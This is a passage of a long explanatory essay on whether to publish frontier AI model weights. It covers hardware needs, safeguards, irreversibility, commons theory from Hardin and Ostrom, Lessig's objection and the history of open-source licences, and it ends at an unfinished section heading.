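# Releasing frontier model weights: the knowledge-commons case, the misuse case and the ways to govern release

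## What releasing model weights means

A trained AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. The developer can keep this file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish the file so that anyone may copy, run and change it. Meta made publication familiar with Llama 2 in 2023, and by 2026 companies in China, Europe and the United States were publishing models not far behind the best ones sold. Supporters see published weights as shared knowledge, in the tradition of open-source software, while critics see publication as spreading dangerous abilities to people whom nobody can then stop. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly a developer hands over when it publishes weights, and what it gives up by doing so.

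### The file and the machines that run it

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers, multiplying them by the weights in each layer. It then produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training starts with weights that are close to random and adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions. The model's abilities in grammar, chemistry or computer code depend on these weights, so anyone who has the file containing them has the model.

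Most people never see the weights file. They use a model through an interface, sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back. Researchers may be able to report less about a model they use this way. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), an experiment on how models handle sequences, tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The researchers used Gemini through Google's interface and could not report its size, architecture or full training data, because Google does not disclose them. For Qwen, they could report the number of parameters (8.2 billion), the number of layers (36) and the exact published file.

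Anyone with the file can run the model on a private machine, so that confidential data never leave it, and can keep running the model for as long as the machine lasts. By contrast, when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its interface in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch or break, according to the newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The holder of the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour. A method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, can do this in hours on a single high-end chip. Researchers can study what happens inside the model between question and answer, and anyone with the file can pass it on, altered or not. The file does not contain the training data or training code, so its holder cannot check the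 sources for bias or copyright problems, or repeat the training.

The largest models need powerful hardware to run. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The chip maker AMD (2026) put the file at 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of it consists of separate blocks called experts. Each token passes through only 16 of 896 experts, so computing one token uses about 103 billion parameters. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them must stay loaded. AMD fitted the model onto eight data-centre GPUs, chips that do such arithmetic in parallel, with 288 gibibytes of memory each. The weights alone took up about 191 gibibytes on every chip. NVIDIA lists set-ups with 32 of its H200 chips or 16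 of its GB200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs for a production service, according to the hosting company Northflank, and has published no minimum.

Hardware requirements fall quickly with model size. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, Meta's 30-billion-parameter model, needs only a Mac, or a PC with one consumer GPU. The smallest file listed in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) is 16.6 gibibytes, for an 8-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. In the same list, rounding each weight of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B from 16 bits to 8 shrinks the file from 51.8 gibibytes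 to 28.8.

Larger models are generally more capable, but models of the same size can differ in ability. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, includes nine open-weight models, and their scores rise with parameter count (a correlation of 0.82). Yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models of trillion-parameter size with about half as many parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than Kimi K3 at the same size, through further training alone. One set of finance exams is weak evidence about general ability, but the results suggest that hardware is less of a barrier than the figures for Kimi K3 imply, because better training can make a smaller model equally capable. People without the hardware can also pay a hosting service to run the model, and seven such services offered Muse Spark Open on the day Meta published it.

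### From closed interface to full release

Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls. Access can still differ between users. 吴 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, that OpenAI offered its GPT-6 Astra first to business customers in a trusted-access programme, with wider access to follow within days. Structured access means giving vetted people controlled use of a model while its weights stay private. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, with checks between the steps.

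With a gated download, the developer gives the weights only to people who have identified themselves or accepted certain terms. Once someone has the file, however, they can copy it and repost it for everyone. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps other details about it undisclosed. A few developers also publish the training data and code. The American institute AI2 does this with its OLMo models, and a Swiss public consortium did it with a national model trained on public supercomputers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with the Swiss example.

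Companies and journalists often call everything past the gate "open source". The announcement on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025), is typical. In software the term means that users receive the source code, the readable instructions from which a program is built, under a licence that lets them use, change and share it. Weights are closer to the finished program, and the nearest thing to source code would be the training data and the training code. (The comparison is imperfect, since fine-tuning makes weights much easier to alter than a finished program usually is.)

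The Open Source Initiative, which oversees open-source software licences, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. The definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the model, and that developers release enough code and information about its training data to make this possible. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the definition requires.

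Many people nonetheless think the definition is too lenient. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, traces the disagreement to training data. One camp holds that "open source" means little unless developers release all of the data. The other replies that copyright, privacy and data-protection problems make this impractical, so very few models would ever qualify. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework avoids a yes-or-no answer by sorting models into tiers, according to which components the developer has released and under what licences. Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, would have European funders require any project that wants public money to meet the definition, and give more to projects that reach the higher tiers. Most of the models in the dispute over frontier releases are open-weight models and would not meet the definition.

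### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers can put safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse, in two places. One is the weights themselves. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a cyberattack, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never becomes good at the subject. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the model. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights were going public.

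The other place for safeguards is around the model, on the servers of whoever runs it. Filters check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. The operator can also monitor for patterns of abuse, close abusers' accounts and watermark the model's output. Companies can rely heavily on these measures. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that, given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it. The company first strengthened its monitoring and its protections against cyber misuse, and it put tighter limits on who could use some of the advanced cyber functions, as 吴 reported.

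Published weights don't include the developer's filters, usage logs or account controls, so the developer can't filter or log what someone does with them on a private machine, or suspend that person's access. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) find that publication breaks protective measures that assume a developer still controls deployment, such as restricting access, monitoring use and rolling back a release. Their finding is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes frontier weights itself. Flaws are also harder to fix, because a corrected version of an open-weight model helps only those who install it, whereas the operator of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once.

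Companies that host open-weight models can run filters and monitoring, so many ordinary users will still be subject to them, but a person with bad intentions can avoid those hosts. Safeguards built into the weights come with every copy, but fine-tuning can remove them. Tamper resistance is how well such safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Tse and colleagues add that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safeguards by accident. They argue that the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But they also point out that one group that removes a model's safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone else.

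### A step in one direction

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026. On 10 August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to publish the weights of version 1.2, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*. PyTorch announced the release on 15 October in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta could still take down the download page and keep its next model closed, but the copies on other people's machines would go on working because there is no "kill switch", as Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

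In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds and persuaded OpenAI to withhold its latest release, then lifted the controls within weeks. It could not have cut off access, even briefly, to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Baker uses the episode to argue that European ministries and companies should be wary of building on a model that officials in another country can turn off. Regulators are alarmed that released weights cannot be withdrawn, but for many users this is a reason to want them.

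The asymmetry also affects when to release a model. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, so doubt about what the model can do is a reason to wait. Tse and colleagues conclude that the test thresholds that trigger caution before release should be more conservative for open-weight models than for closed ones. The strength of the argument for waiting depends on what is lost by waiting and on what other developers have already published. If an equally capable model can already be downloaded, withholding another prevents little harm. Much of the debate therefore concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

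### Who releases weights at the end of 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its interface on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, only one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index (58 to 55), according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Z.ai publishes the GLM series, including GLM-5.2 and, after a delay, GLM-5.3. DeepSeek publishes its V4 models. Alibaba has released many sizes of Qwen and announced in July that it would open a version with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). In Europe the main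 publisher is Mistral, which published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

American companies are more divided. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. OpenAI sells closed models but published the weights of two smaller ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Researchers still use both. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of models that work with software tools, includes them alongside Gemma 4, the open-weight family that Google offers beside its closed Gemini models. Meta has changed course twice in a year. Its closed Muse Spark in April looked like a departure from open weights, but the company then released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August and the larger Muse Spark Open in October. The licence for Muse Spark Open limits commercial use. AiSeek's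 *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) notes that Meta itself describes the model as less capable than Muse Wonder, which the company had released three days earlier.

The debate over releasing weights is mostly about the most capable models. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models whose risky capabilities approach or match the frontier, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem. Sunil reports Zuckerberg's argument that fear of AI should not justify concentrating it in a few companies, and that everyone should be able to direct such systems. Hedlin grants that users can often remove the protections against hacking and bioweapons, but opposes an American ban because it would leave the field to Chinese developers. People on each side can agree on nearly every fact about how weights work and still disagree about whether developers should withhold or delay models above some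 level of ability, and about who should make the irreversible decision to release them.

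## What commons theory says about model weights

Supporters of open release often call published weights a commons. In everyday speech the word means something everybody shares, such as a village green or Wikipedia, but it also has a technical meaning. Since the 1960s researchers have studied why some groups ruin the resources they share while others look after them for centuries, and legal scholars have extended this work to knowledge and software. They distinguish open access, where anyone may take from a resource without limit, from a governed commons, whose users make and enforce rules for its use and upkeep. If publishing weights creates only open access, nobody should expect the people who download them to police one another.

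### Pastures and irrigation canals

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument about shared resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He pictured a pasture open to all, where each herder decides alone whether to add another animal. The owner keeps all the profit from the animal, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose ten herders use a full pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 2 in damage, split equally among the herders. The owner gains 1 and loses only 0.2, so adding the animal benefits the owner. If all ten herders add one, each gains 1 and loses 2. In general, with n herders, a gain of b and total damage of d per animal, adding an animal benefits its owner whenever b is greater than d/n, but harms the group as a whole whenever d is greater than b.

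Nobody in Hardin's pasture makes rules or turns newcomers away, so he was describing open access. In a later encyclopedia entry for the economics website Econlib, he blamed the ruin more precisely on an "unmanaged commons" and noted that some old English pastures had survived because custom limited each herder to a fixed number of animals.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied shared resources that had lasted, including mountain land in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. These are common-pool resources: keeping people out is costly, and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. Records of fines from Castellón, in eastern Spain, show how well such a system could work. In 1443 about 1,000 households each had roughly 25 chances to take water out of turn, and the records list about 200 thefts, or 0.8 per cent of those 25,000 chances.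 The guards surely missed some, but Ostrom points out that even four times that rate would be remarkably low. The usual fine was a few pennies at most.

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the successful systems had in common and found none. She then identified eight more general design principles that they shared. In a later chapter in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, eds., 2009), she reported on 33 studies that had tested the principles. Twenty-four supported them moderately or strongly, and one strongly contradicted them. She doubted that any list could be both necessary and sufficient for success, and she warned planners against using hers as a blueprint. But she thought a shared resource with none of the eight would probably fail quickly.

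### Knowledge, which copying does not use up

Unlike taking water from a shared supply, downloading weights leaves the file intact for everyone else. Thomas Jefferson noticed the same about ideas, as Levine recalls in a chapter of *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007), the book that did most to bring knowledge into commons theory. Hess and Ostrom divide knowledge into ideas, artifacts and facilities. For a language model, the network design is an idea, the weights file is an artifact, and the data centres and download sites are facilities. Ideas don't wear out, but artifacts need maintenance and facilities get crowded.

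In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Eduardo Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains why Hess and Ostrom thought commons theory still applied to knowledge. Copying a dataset does not deplete it, but the labour needed to curate, document and host it and defend its licence is scarce. A knowledge commons is therefore more likely to suffer from neglect, or from owners restricting access to parts of it, than from too many users. Published weights fit this description fairly well. The file does not decay, but someone must pay to host it, keep it working with new software and publish corrected versions. In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, Rufus Pollock thinks the comparison with pastures and fisheries still misleads people, because knowledge is so unlike physical goods.

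English landowners once enclosed common fields, and the legal scholar James Boyle called the growth of intellectual property a "second enclosure movement". He also edited *The Public Domain* (2003), the journal issue in which Hess and Ostrom wrote about information as a common-pool resource. Pollock also objects to Boyle's phrase, partly because he thinks the original enclosures probably did more good than harm. The similar complaint about AI is that developers train on the writing of millions of people and then put the result behind a paid interface. Open Future's *Exploring commons-based approaches to machine learning* describes a paper in which Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth argue that much of a model's value comes from shared material, while its maker may keep most of the profit. Developers who publish the weights give something back, but doing so does not pay the people who wrote the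 texts or give them a say.

Commons theory also addresses who produces shared resources. In 2002 Yochai Benkler, another legal scholar, explained how volunteers without bosses or contracts can sometimes outperform companies, a process he called commons-based peer production. In Garrido-Merchán's summary of the conditions, the work must divide into modules, the pieces must be small and varied in size, and combining them must take little effort. Software often meets all three. A volunteer can fix one fault in an evening, test the fix and send it to a maintainer, who can add it to the main version in minutes.

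A frontier training run meets none of Benkler's conditions for peer production very well. It runs for weeks or months on thousands of chips and adjusts all the weights together, so volunteers cannot each produce a share of them separately. Some work before and after the run does suit volunteers, such as cleaning data, writing tests and fine-tuning the finished model for a particular language. Even then, combining many people's fine-tuned versions into one better model is much harder than combining their changes to a program. Federated learning makes training somewhat easier to share, because several organisations can train one model without pooling their raw data, but the participants still need a lot of computing power. Benkler's account explains the active community around open-weight models much better than it explains the models themselves, which mostly come from a few companies that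 can stop publishing them at any time.

### One weight file and eight principles

Meta's Muse Spark Open, the large model whose licence limits commercial use, is a reasonable test of Ostrom's principles. Her first principle is clear boundaries around the resource and the people entitled to use it, because few people will invest in upkeep if strangers can take the benefit. A boundary on paper is not enough. Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve appears on many maps, but in a survey of one farming community in its buffer zone, almost 80 per cent of the farmers knew nothing about it. In her chapter for Ingram and Hong, Ostrom welcomed a proposal to add that users must be able to defend the resource against outsiders. Meta's licence sets a boundary on paper, but Meta cannot stop someone who ignores it from copying the file. The resource itself has no clear boundary either, since people can make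 compressed and fine-tuned versions and will disagree about when one of these stops being Muse Spark.

People should also take in proportion to what they contribute. In one federation of Philippine irrigation groups, the three groups that supplied 48 per cent of the labour and materials received 55 per cent of the water. Someone who downloads Muse Spark Open gets the whole model and need not contribute anything. A copyleft licence would require people who distribute modified versions to pass on the same freedoms, but would require nothing of people who only use the model. Using the model without contributing does not hurt other users, but it leaves Meta to pay for the next version alone, and Meta may decide not to publish it.

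Collective choice means that most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Meta wrote the licence for Muse Spark Open and can write a different one next time. Users who dislike Meta's decisions can alter their own copies, which gives each of them much freedom but no say as a group. Meta could create a users' council with real votes, which might govern later versions but could not bind people who already had the file.

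Of Ostrom's principles, monitoring and graduated sanctions are the hardest to apply to a published file. In Valencia, farmers waiting for their turn at the water could easily watch the person ahead of them, and paid guards patrolled the canals. In the hills of Nepal, Ostrom saw a cow penned in the middle of a village. Its owner had broken the irrigation rules after a warning, so other members had locked up the cow, and the village council was giving away its milk until the owner paid a modest fee. Small penalties like this work because everyone knows who broke the rules and because harsher penalties are available. The Philippine groups, for example, could expel a member and confiscate the member's land. Companies that host Muse Spark Open could use graduated penalties on their own customers, from a warning to a closed account, but a person whom every host has expelled still has the file and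 can use it unseen.

Quick, cheap ways of settling disputes can still work after release. Murcia's water court, the Council of Good Men, met every Thursday to hear farmers' complaints, and the companies that host or build on Muse Spark could agree on a panel of their own, though only people with a reason to cooperate would turn up. The right to organise depends on whether governments let users set up their own institutions, and publishing the weights doesn't change that. Rules can also be nested. Large irrigation systems have one set of rules for the main canals and another for the farmers along each branch, and hosts, download sites and national bodies could divide their work in a similar way.

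Dispute resolution, the right to organise and nested levels of governance can therefore still work after release, at least among people who want to take part. Boundaries, monitoring and sanctions can work only on servers that somebody controls. Fair contributions and collective choice are realistic for the next version but not for copies already in circulation.

Ostrom's work with Edella Schlager leads to the same conclusion. They split property into five rights: to enter, to take, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. Fishers and irrigators often governed their resource well without the right to sell it, but the right to exclude others helped them a great deal. Once weights are released, anyone who downloads them can take them and change a private copy, but nobody, including the developer, can exclude others from having a copy.

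Free software is as easy to copy as model weights, yet Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, has a community with working rules. Those rules govern the main version of Linux. Maintainers decide which changes go in, and contributors accept their decisions because they want their work included. Nobody governs what a stranger does with a copy. A model project could work the same way, and the researchers behind BLOOM, a language model trained on a public supercomputer, tried something close to this. *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment*, in The Wealth of the Commons, defines a commons as a way of managing a resource, not as the resource itself. By that definition, publishing weights creates open access. The weights can become part of a governed commons, but only if people build an institution to manage them.

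Garrido-Merchán reaches a similar view through a taxonomy. It crosses five layers of AI (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with Ostrom's eight principles to make a grid of forty cells. An institution occupies some of these cells. A group of hospitals training a model together, for instance, tends to be strong on boundaries and monitoring but weak on graduated sanctions. The taxonomy places open access and a governed commons at different points on a scale of openness. Garrido-Merchán also argues that a commons confined to one layer is fragile, because open weights trained on undisclosed data and run on privately owned computers do not change who holds power.

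The taxonomy is less convincing about why weights count as a commons. Garrido-Merchán requires that a resource be "subtractable", meaning that careless use or neglect degrades it, and admits that copying does not degrade weights. He answers that the developer's choice of how to release them is an act of governance. That is true, but it shows only that someone controlled the weights before release. The cost of upkeep is a better reason to apply commons theory.

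### Harm to people outside the commons

Hardin's argument about the pasture gives no reason to withhold weights. Herders ruin a shared pasture by overgrazing it, but a million people can use the same weights without leaving less for the next person. Hardin wrote in his Econlib entry that an unmanaged commons can work well where nothing is scarce, as when early American settlers hunted freely because game was plentiful.

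Misuse of a model resembles pollution, which Hardin's 1968 article discusses in a less famous passage, more than it resembles overgrazing. Hardin described pollution as the same tragedy in reverse, because people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river bears only a small part of the cost. Similarly, someone who uses open weights to run a fraud gets the money, while the victims bear the loss. Because nobody can fence the air as they would a pasture, Hardin wanted laws or taxes that would make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it.

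The comparison with pollution fails in one respect, because polluters usually breathe some of the air they pollute, while the victims of a fraud may never have used the model or known that it existed. Ostrom's principles do little for such people, since they are about how users can protect a resource they depend on and how those bound by the rules can have a say in them. A fishing village can manage its fish well and still pour sewage onto the next village's beach. The users of a model could likewise agree on rules that were fair to all of them but left outsiders exposed.

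Commons theory has most to offer where harms are frequent, modest and visible, but critics of open release worry mainly about harms that are rare and severe. Castellón's irrigators could live with a theft rate of 0.8 per cent because each theft took only a little water from the others. If a million people held a set of weights and broke the rules at the same rate, 8,000 of them would be offenders. That might be tolerable if they used the model for spam or petty fraud, but even one could be too many if it helped them make a biological weapon, and small fines and patient neighbours would be a poor defence against that.

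### Limits from within the sharing tradition

People who believe in sharing have sometimes set limits on it themselves. In research data, the best-known case for openness is the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Indigenous scholars and organisations responded with the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) because they had seen outsiders collect data about their peoples, lands and medicines, share it widely and use it without asking them. Garrido-Merchán notes that CARE gives control to communities and not only to individuals. CARE allows sharing but requires that the people whom the data describe have a say in who uses the data and for what. This is hard to honour once weights are published, because a community can ask a developer to leave its records out of the next training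 run but cannot remove what existing copies of a model have learned.

By 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The board wanted officials to pass the full papers to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers paused such experiments. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a practical way to share the details with selected people only. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's.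 *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

Both sides of the argument over weights can cite this episode, which shows that scientists committed to open publication will sometimes wait, and that partial secrecy is hard to organise and may not last. Delay works as well for weights as for the flu papers, but redaction does not. An editor could have cut the methods from the papers and kept the findings, but nobody can go through a finished weights file and delete only the dangerous parts.

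### Lessig's objection and the replies

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, founded Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely, and served on the board of the Free Software Foundation, so his doubts about open weights surprised many people. In July 2024 he argued in *The Economist* that people were applying open-source principles to AI too readily. He wrote that society has to weigh what others might learn from a model's weights against the danger of misuse, and that for highly capable models "At some point, that risk is clearly too great", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* (2024). According to a reader's summary by Pedro (2024), *Should AI models be freely available by Lawrence Lessig*, he would have developers share source code, training data and the code for running a model without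 constraint, and would significantly restrict only the weights.

This division fits commons theory quite well. Volunteers can improve code and data piece by piece, but only the weights give a stranger the working model.

Lessig put the point more bluntly in an interview, Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He compared open weights to a bomb that anyone can have for free and that nobody may be able to defuse, and said nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country nuclear weapons. The comparison is too strong, because a bomb has one use and a language model has thousands. Lessig granted that open models may be the only way for poorer countries to get AI, and that the models of the time probably posed no significant risk. He would worry less if chips had kill switches for dangerous models, or if users could not remove safeguards.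 His better argument is that someone can believe in Linux without believing that every risk should be open to everyone. That argument is less hypothetical now that OpenAI has rated one of its closed models "Critical" for cyberattacks.

David Siegel, a founder of the investment firm Two Sigma and an advocate of openness, concedes in Fortune (2026) that a research paper only describes a capability, whereas AI software is the capability. But he thinks the same worry would apply to science, and societies do not respond by classifying physics, although American law does treat the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone works it out. The history of science supports his view that openness should be the rule, but it also leaves room for the kind of exception that Lessig wants. Siegel's stronger arguments are that closed models leak and get jailbroken, and that keeping them closed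 lets a few firms decide what everyone else may build. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) took the last argument further, warning that restricting very powerful models could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society.

Other supporters have been careful about how much they claim. In 2024 a coalition of civil-society groups and academics wrote to the US government in favour of open models, but said, "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial" (quoted by the Copyright Society). AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back, but grants that frontier models may pose new and unfamiliar risks. Companies have been bolder. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter from 35 firms, including Microsoft and Palantir, that warned Washington against restricting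 open models too much, Tech Policy Press reported. Willison (2026) writes that the letter relies partly on the idea that a broad community can examine open weights and improve them over time, and notes that Anthropic did not sign it. The community can examine open weights, and can improve them through fine-tuning and tools, but the claim about improvement holds much less for the training run that produces a frontier model.

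Another case for open weights rests on individual ownership, and would hold even if nobody built a governed commons around them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that an AI can only really belong to its user if its weights are open, because a company that rents out access can change the terms. The essay compares this to the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", and admits that the same freedom removes any gatekeeper who might stop a criminal. This is a case for private property, with each user owning a copy, which is closer to Hardin's fenced field than to the community-run canals Ostrom studied.

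## What open-source licences can and cannot control

A developer that publishes weights can no longer decide who has them, but it can attach a licence that sets terms for their use. Programmers have done this with software since the 1980s. Their licences have often made companies share code but have rarely stopped anyone from using it to do harm, and the reasons for both results largely apply to models too.

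### How a licence gets its force

Copyright lets the author of a work, including a computer program, decide who may copy, change or distribute it. An open-source licence gives everyone permission to do these things in advance, usually on conditions. Someone who copies the program without meeting the conditions has no permission and so infringes the copyright.

For a long time it was unclear whether this applied to software that its authors gave away. Robert Jacobsen led a project that wrote free software for model railways. Its licence let anyone copy the code provided that they credited the authors and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product without doing either. A trial judge thought this could be a breach of contract at most. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US federal appeals court disagreed because the words "provided that"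 made credit a condition of the permission to copy. The two sides settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

What an author can win in court depends on whether the user broke a contract or infringed copyright. For a broken contract, courts usually award the money the author lost, which is close to nothing if the product was free. For infringement, they can also order the copying to stop.

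An author cannot make a licence term a condition of copyright just by calling it one. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another US appeals court considered a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms forbade. The court held that players who used the program broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying, changing or distributing the game. It suggested that failure to pay might be different. A ban on using a model for fraud looks more like the ban on automatic play than like Jacobsen's demand for credit. American copyright law therefore seems to help developers enforce terms about credit and money more than terms about harm.

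### Copyleft and permissive licences

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, wrote the first GNU General Public License (GPL) in 1989. Anyone may run, study, change and share a GPL program, but whoever distributes a modified version must offer its source code and pass on the same freedoms, a requirement called copyleft. In 2003 programmers noticed that a popular Linksys router ran on Linux, which is under the GPL, and that Linksys had not published the code. Cisco, which had just bought Linksys, released the code under pressure, and volunteers used it to build OpenWrt, a free system for routers. The programmers could detect the violation because they could buy the router and examine its software, and they could put pressure on Cisco because it was easy to locate and had a reputation to protect.

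Copyleft takes effect when someone distributes a program, so a company that changes a GPL program and only runs it on its own servers does not have to share its source code. The Affero GPL (AGPL), a stricter version, requires the company to offer that code to people who use the modified program over a network. This difference would matter a great deal for large models, which most people use through a host. A host could fine-tune a model under the ordinary GPL, sell access to the result and keep the new weights private. The GPL also defines source code as the preferred form for making changes, which for a model could be the training data, the weights or both.

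Permissive licences impose far fewer conditions. The MIT licence lets people "deal in the Software without restriction", provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with every copy. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces this grant from an early Kimi model. Apache 2.0 also requires people to mark the files they change. It lets them use the contributors' patents, but they lose that permission if they sue over patents in the software. Under either licence, a company can change a program and keep its own version closed.

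### Why the open-source movement refused to forbid harmful uses

The Open Source Initiative judges licences by its Open Source Definition, which dates from 1998 and grew out of guidelines that Bruce Perens had drafted for Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group. Clause 6 forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples of fields that a licence may not exclude. (The initiative's separate definition for AI keeps the freedom to use a system for any purpose.)

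In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data format, added a restriction on use to the MIT licence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The Linux distributions Debian and Fedora treated the modified licence as non-free, and in 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from including code under it. Crockford often said in talks that a lawyer at IBM had asked for an exemption because the company could not be sure what its customers would do. He gave IBM and its "minions" permission to use the software for evil, but nobody who intended harm is known to have asked for an exemption.

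A more serious attempt followed in September 2019. The programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a software company, had a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency, and took down some of his code that Chef relied on. Chef soon restored it from copies, as the licence allowed. That month Coraline Ada Ehmke, a developer known for writing a widely used code of conduct, published the Hippocratic License, which forbade uses that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Open Source Initiative promptly stated that it was not an open-source licence, and Perens argued that it would not work in court. Protests by employees and customers, rather than any licence term, led Chef to announce that it would not renew the contract.

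The open-source movement had several good reasons for refusing restrictions on use, and did not refuse them out of indifference to harm. Licence writers disagree about what is harmful, and their restrictions can stay in place after circumstances change. In *The Open Source Definition*, Perens (1999) recalled a University of California licence that barred the South African police from using a circuit-design program, and pointed out that the ban made little sense once apartheid had ended. Restrictions can also reflect their writers' politics. The licence for GLM-130B, a 2022 model from the group behind Z.ai, forbade acts that might undermine China's national unity.

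The bans would also accumulate. Debian contains tens of thousands of packages, and if even a few hundred authors each banned something, nobody could use the whole system without studying all the bans. In *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them*, Stallman (2012) added that such terms might be unenforceable, and that people should use means other than software licences to stop torture.

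Ehmke and others in the "ethical source" movement replied that letting everyone use a program for anything is also a moral choice. They have a point, and the lawyer at IBM showed that large companies do read the terms. But the episode also showed that such a clause affects the users who take it seriously. IBM had to ask permission because it wanted to comply with a vague sentence.

The argument that licence restrictions pile up is weaker for AI, because a product may use one or two models while an operating system uses thousands of packages. One model can also do much more damage than most software packages. But enforcement is at least as doubtful for AI, because someone can run a model in private and leave nothing to inspect.

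### From BLOOM and Llama to MIT

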